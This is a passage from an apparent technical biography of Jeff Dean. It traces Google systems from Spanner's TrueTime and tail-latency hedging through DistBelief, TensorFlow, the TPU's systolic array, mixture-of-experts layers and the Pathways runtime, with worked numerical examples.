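Recovering from failures matters more for larger jobs. Suppose again that each machine fails once in three years, and that a system that can't recover has to start over after any failure. A one-hour query on 100 machines has about a 0.4% chance of interruption, so writing every intermediate result to disk is mostly wasted effort. For a ten-hour job on 2,000 machines, the chance is about 53%. Pavlo and colleagues tested clusters of the size that suited databases best, while Google had built MapReduce for much larger ones.

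The two sides moved closer together. *MapReduce and Parallel DBMS* (Stonebraker, Abadi and colleagues, 2010), published in the same issue as the reply, described MapReduce as a complement to databases, well suited to extracting and transforming data before loading it. Programmers outside Google were already adding higher-level languages to Hadoop, including Pig and Hive, so that people didn't have to write map and reduce functions by hand. Meanwhile, Google was building a system with many of the database features that Bigtable lacked.

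### Spanner brings back transactions

Google's own engineers had also complained that Bigtable was hard to use when copies in different data centers had to agree at all times, and they often asked for transactions across rows. At least 300 applications, including Gmail, had adopted Google's Megastore system for its simpler data model and synchronized copies, even though it was slow. In *Spanner* (2013), a lightly revised version of their 2012 conference paper, Corbett, Dean and colleagues wrote that they had only slowly realized they should supply the database features Bigtable lacked. The project had taken more than five years by then.

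They also reversed the earlier judgment about transactions. Corbett and colleagues argued that programmers should have transactions and deal with any slowness when it arises, instead of constantly working around the lack of them. Spanner also offered tables with declared columns and a query language based on SQL.

Spanner's first major user was F1, the new system behind Google's advertising business. The old system used MySQL, a conventional database, and split customers' data among many machines. Spanner redistributes data automatically, whereas the last redistribution in the old system had taken more than two years and involved dozens of teams.

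Spanner stores copies of each piece of data in several places, often in different data centers. One copy acts as leader, and a write succeeds once a majority of the copies have recorded it. If a transaction involves pieces of data with different leaders, Spanner uses two-phase commit, in which each leader first confirms that it can carry out its part and a coordinator then signals them all to proceed. In tests, two-phase commit took an average of 14.6 milliseconds with one group of copies participating, 33.8 with 50 and 122.5 with 200.

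The remaining problem is to order transactions correctly when they happen on machines far apart. Spanner gives each transaction a timestamp, but no two clocks match perfectly. Suppose an advertiser pays money into an account and a campaign then spends it. The payment happens at a true time of 1,000 milliseconds on a machine whose clock is 4 milliseconds fast, so its timestamp is 1,004. The campaign spends the money 2 milliseconds later on a machine whose clock is 3 milliseconds slow, so that transaction's timestamp is 999. Anyone who reads the database as of timestamp 1,000 will see the spending but not the payment.

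Google's solution was TrueTime, a clock service that returns a range instead of a single time and guarantees that the true time lies within it. Each data center has several time servers, most with GPS receivers and the rest with atomic clocks, because the two fail for different reasons. Every machine checks these servers every 30 seconds. Google assumes that a machine's clock could drift by up to 200 microseconds a second between checks, or 6 milliseconds in all. Communication with the servers adds about 1 millisecond, so the uncertainty on either side of the clock's reading grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds before dropping again at the next check. It averages 4 milliseconds.

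Spanner gives a transaction a timestamp no earlier than the latest time in the current range. Then, in a step called commit wait, it hides the result until that timestamp has definitely passed.

With an uncertainty of 4 milliseconds, the same two machines put the payment and the spending in the correct order. At a true time of 1,000, the first machine's clock reads 1,004, so its range is 1,000 to 1,008 and the payment gets the timestamp 1,008. The machine then waits until the earliest time in its range is past 1,008. This happens just after a true time of 1,008, so the wait is 8 milliseconds, twice the uncertainty. The campaign spends the money at a true time of 1,010, when the second machine's clock reads 1,007 and its range is 1,003 to 1,011. The spending gets the timestamp 1,011, which is later than the payment's.

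This works as long as the ranges are right. By the time the first transaction becomes visible, the true time is later than its timestamp. Any transaction that starts afterwards gets a timestamp at least as late as the true time, so its timestamp is later than the first one's, without the two machines having to communicate.

More accurate clocks shorten the wait, which would be at least 200 milliseconds if the clock uncertainty were 100. With Google's uncertainty of 4 milliseconds, the wait was a small part of the commit time, which for F1 averaged 72 milliseconds at one site and 103 across several. Spanner could also usually wait while the copies were communicating, which they had to do anyway. The guarantee fails if a clock drifts faster than Google assumes. Corbett and colleagues considered this risk acceptable because bad processors were six times as common as bad clocks in Google's machines.

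They also tested a data center failure by shutting down all the servers at the site that held the leaders. Reads fell almost to zero and recovered about ten seconds later, once the other sites had elected new leaders. F1's team barely noticed the failures that occurred in practice.

Dean's contribution to Spanner is the hardest to judge. The paper lists its 26 authors, including Dean, in alphabetical order, and the corresponding author is Hsieh. The acknowledgments credit Luiz Barroso and Bob Felderman in particular with helping to make TrueTime happen. By the time the conference paper came out in 2012, Dean was also working on neural networks at Google Brain, including on DistBelief, the team's software for training them on a cluster.

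### The Tail at Scale

MapReduce could wait a few minutes before starting a backup task, but a search engine has to answer in a fraction of a second. Its slowest machine can delay the whole answer, as Google had found when it moved its index into memory. Dean and Barroso (2013) calculated how quickly this problem grows with the number of machines in *The Tail at Scale*.

Suppose a server usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If servers slow down independently of each other, a query that must wait for 100 such servers has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting no slow responses. The other 63% of queries take a second or more.

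Measurements from a real Google service showed the same effect. A single randomly chosen server finished 99% of requests within 10 milliseconds. All of the servers answered within 140 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and half of that time was spent waiting for the slowest 5%.

Engineers cannot remove every cause of delay, because machines share networks, run maintenance jobs and slow down when they get too hot. Dean and Barroso therefore recommended ways to work around slow machines. One is the hedged request, in which a program sends its request to one copy of the data and, if the answer is late, sends it to a second copy and uses whichever response arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 values from a Bigtable table spread over 100 servers, hedging after 10 milliseconds cut the time for the slowest one in 1,000 reads from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while adding only 2% more requests.

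A variant, the tied request, goes to two servers almost at once, and each copy identifies the other server. The server that starts first sends the other a message to cancel its copy. In a Google test, this reduced the median delay by 16% and the delay for the slowest one in 1,000 requests by nearly 40%.

These methods closely resemble MapReduce's backup tasks, but they work over milliseconds instead of minutes. They also require a second copy of the data on a machine that isn't slow for the same reason. A "query of death" can crash every server that receives it, so sending more copies could crash more servers. Google's large search systems therefore generally tried every request on one or two servers first, and sent it to the others only if those answered successfully.

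### Hadoop, HBase, Cassandra and the end of MapReduce at Google

Google published the designs of MapReduce and Bigtable but not the code, so others wrote their own versions. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were building an open-source search engine, Nutch, when the papers on the Google File System and MapReduce came out. They implemented both designs, and in 2006 this part of Nutch became a separate project, Hadoop, with Yahoo as its main backer. HBase followed as an open-source version of Bigtable that runs on Hadoop's file system.

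Cassandra, which Facebook released in 2008, took its data model and sorted files from Bigtable, but its way of distributing data among equal machines, without a master, came from Amazon's Dynamo. One of Cassandra's two creators, Avinash Lakshman, had worked on Dynamo. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's operating systems group gave the Bigtable paper its Hall of Fame Award for influential work, as Kestelyn and Brukman (2016) announced for Google in *Bigtable paper earns the SIGOPS 2016 Hall of Fame Award*.

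Google moved away from MapReduce in stages. In 2010, Percolator replaced the MapReduce jobs that built Google's search index. Daniel Peng and Frank Dabek had designed Percolator to update the index page by page. With MapReduce, adding a few new pages meant processing the whole collection again. Percolator ran on Bigtable and added transactions across rows, which Bigtable lacked.

For other large jobs, engineers increasingly used FlumeJava, which Google described in a paper the same year. They wrote a sequence of steps as one program, and FlumeJava combined the steps and ran them, at first as MapReduce jobs. The paper's lead author was Craig Chambers, who had supervised Dean's doctorate on compilers and had since joined Google. In June 2014 Hölzle told Google's developer conference that the company no longer really used MapReduce.

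## 2011 to 2018: Google Brain, TensorFlow and the TPU

Dean returned to neural networks in late 2011. He told Latent Space that from about 2008 or 2009, computers were fast enough and data sets large enough for neural networks to tackle real problems, such as recognizing speech. He wanted to train much larger networks on Google's clusters, so he revived the two ways of dividing up the work that he had compared in his 1990 undergraduate thesis.

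Google Brain began at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative ideas. Dean worked there with Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, and Andrew Ng, a visiting Stanford professor. Some accounts list Ng and Corrado as the founders, some Ng and Dean, and some all three. Fortune (2016) called Dean one of the team's co-founders and leaders. Ng soon left to start Coursera, an online education company, and Dean led the team from 2012.

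### DistBelief

Dean, Corrado and colleagues considered using MapReduce, Dean's best-known system, but found it ill-suited to training, as they explained in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). MapReduce relies on data that don't change, while training repeats a small calculation many thousands of times and changes the parameters each time. The team therefore wrote DistBelief, which combined the two methods from Dean's thesis.

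DistBelief used model parallelism to split one network across several machines, which had to communicate wherever a connection crossed between them. Networks with fewer of these crossings benefited more. In the team's image networks, each neuron (a unit that combines several inputs into one output) was connected to only a small patch of the layer below, so few connections crossed between machines. The speech network had more crossings because every neuron was connected to every neuron in the next layer.

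| Network | Parameters | Machines | Speed compared with one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 42 million | 8 | 2.2 times |
| Images | 1.7 billion | 81 | More than 12 times |

Using more than eight machines made the speech network slower. Even the large image network ran only about 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, partly because machines kept waiting for the slowest one.

DistBelief then added data parallelism by running many copies of the network, each on its own share of the examples. A parameter server, itself a group of machines, held the official version of the parameters. Each copy repeated three steps:

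1. Fetch the current parameters from the server.
2. Use a small batch of examples to compute how the error changes with each parameter.
3. Send these derivatives to the server, which adjusts the parameters.

The copies did not wait for each other, so if a machine failed, only its own copy stopped. Dean and colleagues called the method Downpour SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the usual name for training on small random batches. With enough machines, it trained the speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that a single GPU took, but because it used a whole cluster, the gain was in speed and not in cost.

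The team also tested a method called Sandblaster, in which a coordinator handed out small portions of a very large batch. Sandblaster used backup tasks, an idea from MapReduce, to cope with slow machines. It worked, but the best version of Downpour was faster on any given number of machines.

### Stale updates

Downpour's weakness is that other copies may change the parameters before a copy finishes computing its derivatives from them, which makes its update stale. A network with one parameter, w, shows when this matters. Suppose the error is (w − 10)²/2, so the best value is 10 and the derivative is w − 10. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first update subtracts 0.1 × (0 − 10), which moves w to 1.

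If two copies both read w = 0, each adds 1 and w becomes 2. Had the second copy waited for the first, w would have been 1.9, so the stale update did almost no harm. With more copies, the gap widens:

| Copies that all read w = 0 | w after their updates | w if each had waited for the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 9.6 |

With 20 copies, w moves to 20, as far from 10 as it started, and the next round sends it back to 0. With 30 copies, w moves to 30 and then to −30, and its distance from 10 doubles every round. A step size of 0.01 would solve the problem for 20 copies, because they would move w to 2, close to the 1.8 that 20 steps in sequence would give. But training would need many more steps.

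Real training is more forgiving, because the copies don't all read the parameters at the same moment. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was little theory to show that the method was safe for deep networks. They found that it worked remarkably well in practice, with two precautions. They trained a single copy for a while before starting the others, and they used a method called Adagrad to give every parameter its own step size:

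step size = γ / √(sum of the squares of the parameter's derivatives so far)

Here γ is a constant. A parameter whose derivatives have been 3 and 4 gets a step of γ/5, while one with derivatives of 0.3 and 0.4 gets a step ten times as large. This slows down parameters that swing widely, which the 20 copies in the example needed.

Four years later, other members of Google Brain and a researcher at OpenAI measured the effect of staleness in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016). They trained an image network with 40 machines and counted how many updates arrived between the time a machine read a parameter and the time it made its own update. The average was 14.5 for the top layer and 39 for the bottom one. Each machine reads the parameters from the bottom layer up and computes the derivatives from the top layer down, so the gap is longest for the bottom layer.

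They also simulated staleness in a small network that recognized handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.36% of the test images with fresh updates, 0.47% when updates were 20 steps old on average, and 0.79% when they were 50 steps old. Training became unstable beyond about 15 steps, so they had to increase the staleness gradually and sometimes start again.

Chen and colleagues preferred to make the machines wait for most of the others, but not the slowest. In a test with 100 machines, the 98th result usually arrived within two seconds, while the last one took longer than that 70% of the time and once took 310 seconds. They estimated that training would finish soonest if the server used the first 96 results and discarded the other four. This applied Dean and Barroso's remedy for slow machines to training. On a large image network, the method was about half a percentage point more accurate than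 training with stale updates. It was also 18 hours faster with 212 machines, though three hours slower with 53. Tolerating stale updates, as DistBelief did, was a reasonable choice for 2012, but it worked less well as the number of machines grew.

### The cat experiment

Google Brain became famous for a network that learned to respond to cats. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels. The network had a billion parameters, compared with around 10 million in other large networks, and trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. DistBelief ran five copies of the network, each spread over 169 machines.

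Because the images had no labels, Le and colleagues trained each stage of the network to represent its input as a set of features and to reduce the error in reconstructing the input from them. They also penalized the use of many features at once. A network that can use only a few features per image does best if those features represent things that appear often, such as edges and, perhaps, faces.

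After training the network, the researchers tested it on labeled images and looked for the neuron whose output best separated one kind of object from everything else.

| Object | Always answering "no" | Best simple filter | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65% | 74% | 82% |
| Human bodies | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Cats | 65% | 68% | 75% |

The network had learned something about cats from unlabeled images, which many researchers had doubted was possible. But the cat neuron was wrong about a quarter of the time, and Le and colleagues needed labeled images to find it. The results also depended on what the videos showed. When the team removed the images in which ordinary face-detection software found a face, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the simple filter's.

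The more useful result came from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. After the network had learned from YouTube frames and ImageNet pictures without their labels, the team trained it further with the labels. It then put 15.8% of the pictures in the right category, out of about 22,000 categories. The previous best was 9.3%, and random guessing would get less than 0.005% right.

About two-thirds of that gain came from the network's design and size, and the rest from unlabeled images. The same network reached 13.6% when trained only on labeled images. The unlabeled images mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1% without them, just below the previous best of 16.7%, and 19.2% with them.

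Quoc Le, who would leave Google with Dean in 2026, was the lead author. Dean was listed seventh of eight authors, and Ng was last. Dean's clearest contribution was his work on DistBelief, without which the experiment could not have run at that scale. He is first author on the DistBelief paper.

### Geoffrey Hinton and smaller models

Researchers could also train large image networks without a cluster. In 2012, two very different systems set records on different image tasks, according to *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016). Google's used 16,000 cores for three days, while one built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two GPUs for six days.

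Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, spent the summer of 2012 with Dean's team, formally as an intern. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, the company Hinton had founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The three, who had shown how much a couple of GPUs could do, joined Dean's team at Google.

Dean also did research with the new arrivals. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger network or a group of networks. Dean told Latent Space that the idea came from work with 300 million images, where about 50 specialist networks together outperformed one general network but were impractical to run.

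In another project, Dean and colleagues combined an image network with one that represented the meanings of words. The image network's training categories included "telescope" and "binoculars" but not "microscope". The combined model could still label a picture of a microscope correctly, because the language network placed the words for similar instruments close together.

### TensorFlow

DistBelief was fast but hard to change. Its parameter server was written in C++ for speed, and most of Google's researchers preferred simpler languages such as Python. They could choose from the layer types and training methods DistBelief offered, but adding a new one often meant rewriting the server.

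Momentum, a common training method, is a good example. It keeps a running velocity for each parameter, so that a series of small pushes in the same direction adds up:

- v ← μv + derivative
- w ← w − ηv

The constant μ, often 0.9, determines how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. DistBelief's server was built to store w and subtract a value from it. To use momentum, an engineer had to change the server to also store v and run extra code at each update.

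TensorFlow replaced this fixed arrangement with a graph. Each point in the graph is an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each connection carries a tensor (a table of numbers with any number of dimensions) from one operation to the next. Parameters are also operations in the graph, each storing a value that other operations can change. With momentum, v is one more stored value, and a researcher can write both lines above in Python.

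The software assigns every operation to a device, which may be a processor, a GPU or a TPU, on one machine or many. Take a network that multiplies its input by one parameter, w. If w is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, one training step with a step size of 0.01 could run like this:

| Operation | Device | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read w | Processor on machine A | 3 |
| Multiply by the input, 2 | GPU on machine B | 6 |
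| Subtract the right answer, 10 | GPU on machine B | −4 |
| Compute the derivative of the squared error, 2 × (−4) × 2 | GPU on machine B | −16 |
| Subtract 0.01 × (−16) from w | Processor on machine A | 3.16 |

Only two lines in this graph run between machines, one carrying w to machine B and one carrying the derivative back. TensorFlow finds such lines and replaces each with a pair of operations, one to send the tensor and one to receive it, so the researcher doesn't have to write any networking code. TensorFlow also works out the derivatives by following the graph backwards from the error to the parameters.

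When a researcher requests a result from the graph, TensorFlow runs only the operations needed to produce it, so the same graph can be used for training and later for making predictions on a phone. Because parameters are ordinary parts of the graph, researchers could also choose whether machines should wait for each other. Abadi and colleagues had designed TensorFlow for machines that don't wait and so work with stale updates, as in DistBelief. But they had begun to test making machines wait, and found that discarding the slowest results increased throughput by up to 15%.

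TensorFlow handles failures more simply than MapReduce does. It periodically saves the parameters to a file and, after a crash, resumes training from the last saved version. Losing a few updates does little harm because the network can learn the same thing from other examples.

On a single GPU, TensorFlow was about as fast as its main rivals but not the fastest. In an independent test, TensorFlow and Torch each took 81 milliseconds for one training step of the network from Toronto, while Caffe took 324. Neon, a library with hand-written GPU code, was faster than TensorFlow on the other three networks tested.

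Google released TensorFlow as open source in November 2015. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the white paper that came with it, announced a license that allowed anyone, including competitors, to use and modify the software. Google had not published the code for its earlier systems MapReduce and Bigtable. Within about a year, more than 60 teams at Google were using TensorFlow.

The 2016 paper lists its 22 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. They include Dean, Ghemawat and Josh Levenberg, who had worked on MapReduce's interface. Dean describes himself as one of the primary designers and implementors, which is consistent with the paper but not confirmed by it.

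### PyTorch and JAX

TensorFlow's graph made it efficient but awkward to use. In early versions, a Python program had to build the graph before running it. An error could appear long after the line that caused it, and researchers who wanted to see an intermediate value had to request it as a separate result. Networks whose structure changed from one example to the next needed special operations for conditionals and loops.

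PyTorch, which Facebook's AI researchers released in early 2017, runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it. Researchers could use ordinary loops, print any value and use standard debugging tools. PyTorch recorded the operations as they ran, so it could still compute derivatives automatically. People who tried out new ideas every day often valued this convenience more than the speed they could gain from planning the whole graph in advance.

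Google made immediate execution the default in TensorFlow 2.0, in 2019. By then many researchers had switched to PyTorch, and the new version required users to rewrite older programs. Researchers tend to build on each other's published code, so once most new papers came with PyTorch code, they had a strong reason to use PyTorch too.

Google increasingly used JAX, which its researchers released in 2018, instead of TensorFlow. JAX transforms mathematical functions written in Python, for example into functions that compute their derivatives or into compiled programs for a TPU. This restores the advantage of having the whole calculation available before running it, without requiring researchers to build a graph by hand. Google trained its Gemini models with JAX and coordinated the machines with Pathways, a later system by Dean and his colleagues.

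TensorFlow was very influential for several years, but by 2025 PyTorch was the standard choice in AI research and at most companies that trained large models. JAX was the main alternative, especially on TPUs. TensorFlow remained in use mostly in products that already relied on it and in software for running models on phones. Google was working to make PyTorch run better on TPUs, since few outside customers wanted to rewrite their programs to rent or buy a different chip.

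### Why Google built its own chip

Google considered special chips for its data centers as early as 2006, but few programs would have benefited, and those could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), this changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks processed their speech.

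Dean gave more detail in *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), Google's own history of the chip, where he described a rough calculation for hundreds of millions of users. If 300 million people each talked for three minutes a day, an average of 625,000 would be talking at any moment, and the network would have to process all their speech in real time.

Google bought GPUs for training and started a project to build a chip for inference, the running of a trained network. The goal was ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money. The team first tried FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but dropped them because they were no faster than GPUs. It then designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

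The chip saves energy by using less precise numbers. A trained network can usually work with eight-bit whole numbers, which have 256 possible values. If a network's parameters lie between −1 and 1, for example, software can multiply each by 127 and round the result, so that 0.503 becomes 64. Multiplying eight-bit whole numbers takes about a sixth as much energy and chip area as multiplying 16-bit numbers with decimal places.

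### The systolic array

The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers called a systolic array. Data move through it in regular pulses. Each cell holds one parameter. At every pulse, it receives an input from the left and a partial sum from above, multiplies the input by its parameter and adds the result to the sum. It then passes the input right and the new sum down.

A two-by-two grid shows how this works. The top row holds the parameters 3 and 4, the bottom row holds 5 and 6, and the inputs are 1 for the top row and 2 for the bottom row. The correct answers are 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the left column and 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 for the right.

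| Pulse | Top left (3) | Top right (4) | Bottom left (5) | Bottom right (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | | | |
| 2 | | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 + 2 × 5 = **13** | |
| 3 | | | | 4 + 2 × 6 = **16** |

Computation moves diagonally across the grid, and new inputs can follow immediately, so every cell is busy in steady use. Each of the 65,536 cells can do one multiplication and one addition per pulse. At 700 million pulses a second, the full grid can perform about 92 trillion operations a second.

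The chip fetches each input from memory once and uses it 256 times as the input travels along a row. This saves energy because moving a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. Dean told Latent Space that on recent chips, a multiplication takes less than one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), while bringing a parameter from the far side of the chip takes about 1,000. If a chip fetches a parameter for a single example, it uses about 1,001 picojoules for one multiplication. If it uses the same parameter for a batch of 256 examples, the energy falls to about five picojoules per multiplication.

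### What the first TPU achieved

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the work TPUs did at Google, including ones for search ranking, translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On average, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times faster than the Intel processor and Nvidia GPU Google was using at the time, and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

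Part of the TPU's advantage came from its predictable timing. CPUs and GPUs are most efficient on large batches, but users have to wait while a batch fills and runs. The developers of one application required 99% of answers within seven milliseconds, the kind of limit Dean and Barroso had written about.

| Chip | Batch size | Predictions per second at about 7 ms | Share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
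| Intel processor | 16 | 5,482 | 42% |
| Nvidia GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 80% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the Intel processor on one network but only 1.2 times as fast on another, where it matched the GPU. On four of the six networks, the TPU spent much of its time waiting for parameters from its rather slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, but there had been no time to add it.

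The comparison also favored the TPU in some ways. The Intel processor mostly used more precise numbers than the TPU. If eight-bit arithmetic had sped up all six networks on the Intel processor as much as it did the one the team tested, the TPU's largest advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Nvidia was also selling a much faster GPU by the time the paper appeared, although Google could not have bought it in early 2015. Even with these corrections, the gain was large enough to justify the chip.

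### Who made the TPU

Norm Jouppi was the senior architect of the project. The paper has 76 authors. The first four did most of the measurements, and the rest, including Dean, are listed alphabetically. The acknowledgments thank Luiz Barroso and James Laudon in particular for helping to start the project.

By his account of the voice-search estimate, Dean was among those who saw that Google would need a chip like the TPU. His team's software also made the chip easy to use, since the six networks in the test were written in TensorFlow. These contributions do not make him the TPU's designer, although some short accounts of his career suggest he was.

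Dean later helped connect the chip designers with the researchers. He told Latent Space that a new design takes about two years to reach a data center and must then stay useful for three or four more, so the designers have to guess what networks will look like two to six years ahead. Researchers can suggest features for the chip after next, and the designers sometimes set aside a small area of a chip for an idea that may not work out. The researchers also adapt their networks to the chips they will have.

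Jouppi's team also developed the second TPU. Gartenberg quotes him recalling that in late 2014, while the first chip was in production, the team realized that training had become the bottleneck. People thought a training chip would be too complicated, so the team built a training supercomputer instead, linking 256 chips with a very fast network. They gave up the last 10 to 20% of efficiency so that the chip would still suit neural networks nobody had invented yet.

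Google expected to make fewer than 10,000 of the first TPUs but made more than 100,000. It began renting TPUs to its cloud customers in early 2018.

### TPUs in 2026

For years, outsiders could only rent TPUs, but Google has since started selling them too. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the AI company Anthropic wanted at least a million, which Google and Anthropic confirmed in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic ordered several gigawatts of further capacity, to come online from 2027, according to Google Cloud (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of this capacity will come through Google's cloud and some through Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

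According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian described three ways of making money from TPUs. Google rents them out in its own cloud, sells complete systems for customers' data centers, and supplies them to its cloud computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google hoped to capture up to 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue within a few years, and that Meta was in talks to buy TPUs.

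Google does not have enough chips for everyone. Pichai gave first priority to the computing power Google needs for its own most advanced models, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Every TPU that goes to Anthropic helps a direct competitor of Gemini, so Google has to weigh its chip business against its models.

The outside market also depends on a few large buyers. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that Google had tried to interest cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe in offering TPUs alongside GPUs, mostly without success. Google instead made a deal with a start-up, Fluidstack, to install TPUs for Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars of the related leases and debt. The article also reported that Anthropic was exploring a chip of its own.

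## 2018 to 2023: head of Google AI, Pathways and two disputes

When Google split John Giannandrea's job in April 2018, Dean took charge of an AI division with thousands of employees. Until then he had mostly designed systems with small groups of colleagues. He was now also responsible for what his researchers published and how the company treated them. The Verge's *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company's AI chief* suggested that Google had made AI a separate unit to push it into more products.

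Dean's own contributions are harder to identify once he takes the new job. He wrote *Themes from 2021 and Beyond* (Dean, 2022) on behalf of everyone in Google Research, which he ran as a senior vice president. He is also the last author of several papers discussed below, and in machine learning the last author is usually the senior researcher.

### The Pathways idea

In Google's *Introducing Pathways*, published in October 2021, Dean set out a plan for a new kind of AI system. Engineers usually trained a separate network for each task, starting from random parameters. Dean wanted a single model that could learn thousands or millions of tasks and use old skills to learn new ones. For example, learning to estimate the height of land from aerial photographs could help it predict where floodwater would flow.

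The model would also handle several kinds of input. The written word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running would all activate the same concept. The network would be sparse, running only the parts relevant to each task and leaving most of its parameters idle at any moment. Most networks were dense, meaning every parameter took part in every calculation, however easy.

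Dean's post contained no experiments or detailed design. Sparsity was the part with the most prior research, because he and his colleagues had published a method for it four years earlier.

### Mixture of experts

A larger dense network needs more arithmetic for each example, and usually more examples too. If both double, training takes about four times as much arithmetic. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues added parameters with little extra arithmetic. They built a layer out of many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. Mixtures of experts dated back to 1991, but nobody had made them work at this scale inside a larger network.

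The output of the layer is a weighted sum:

y = G₁(x)·E₁(x) + G₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gating network gives it. Most weights are zero, and the software skips those experts. Suppose there are four experts and the gating network keeps the two with the highest scores:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
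|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Not computed | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | Not computed | 0 |

The layer's output is 12.7. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Expert 1 gets a weight of e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. The next word may go to experts 3 and 4. Backpropagation trains the gating network along with the experts, so the gating network learns which expert is useful for which kind of word.

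Without a correction, the gating network kept choosing the same few experts. These got more training and became better, so the network sent them even more words. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training error, proportional to (standard deviation / mean)² of the experts' total weights. If two experts have total weights of 8 and 2, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the squared ratio is 0.36. If both have 5, it is zero. A further penalty evened out the number of examples each expert received.

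Splitting up the examples also made the chips less efficient. GPUs work best on large batches, but if each of 1,024 examples goes to 4 of 256 experts, an expert gets only 16 examples on average. The team pooled the examples from all its machines, so with 16 machines each expert would get 256. The ordinary layers used data parallelism and the experts used model parallelism, the two methods Dean had compared in his undergraduate thesis.

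Shazeer and colleagues tested the method on 829 million words of news. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The counts below exclude the layers that convert words to numbers and back.

| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per word | Perplexity after 10 passes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 | 1,888 |
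| Smaller mixture of experts | 4.3 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 | 240 |
| Larger mixture of experts | 4.4 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 | 1,504 |

The smaller model did slightly better than the earlier one with 6% of the arithmetic per word and 13% of the GPU time. The earlier model improved to 30.6 after 100 passes through the data, and only the larger mixture of experts beat that score. The largest model in the paper had 137 billion parameters. All of them must be stored in some machine's memory even when they are idle, so the method saves arithmetic but not memory.

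### The Pathways software

Google also used the name Pathways for the software it built to train such models. In *Pathways*, Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) explained why the existing software was a poor fit. In JAX and PyTorch, each machine ran its own copy of the same program and started calculations on its own chips, and all the chips did the same calculation in step. This was fast for dense models but awkward when different chips had to do different work, as in models with experts. It also reserved a whole group of chips for one user. On TPUs, a JAX program could not run across more than one pod, a group of chips with its own fast network.

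Pathways has a single controller. A researcher writes one program for the whole calculation, and the system assigns its parts to chips. TensorFlow originally worked this way too, but Barham and colleagues, including Dean and Ghemawat, judged that its design assumed a single, fairly small group of chips. A central controller also has to send its instructions over the data center network, which is typically ten times slower than the connection between a machine and its own chips.

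Pathways hides this delay by preparing steps before their inputs exist. Before a chip can start, its machine has to reserve memory and arrange where the data will arrive. The sizes of the results are usually known in advance, so the machines can do this for many steps at once, using placeholders called futures for results that don't exist yet. Suppose three steps in a row each need 5 milliseconds of preparation and 2 of computing:

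| Preparation | Step 1 ends | Step 2 ends | Step 3 ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 7 ms | 12 ms | 17 ms |
| All steps at once | 7 ms | 9 ms | 11 ms |

If the size of a result depends on the data, Pathways falls back on preparing the steps in order.

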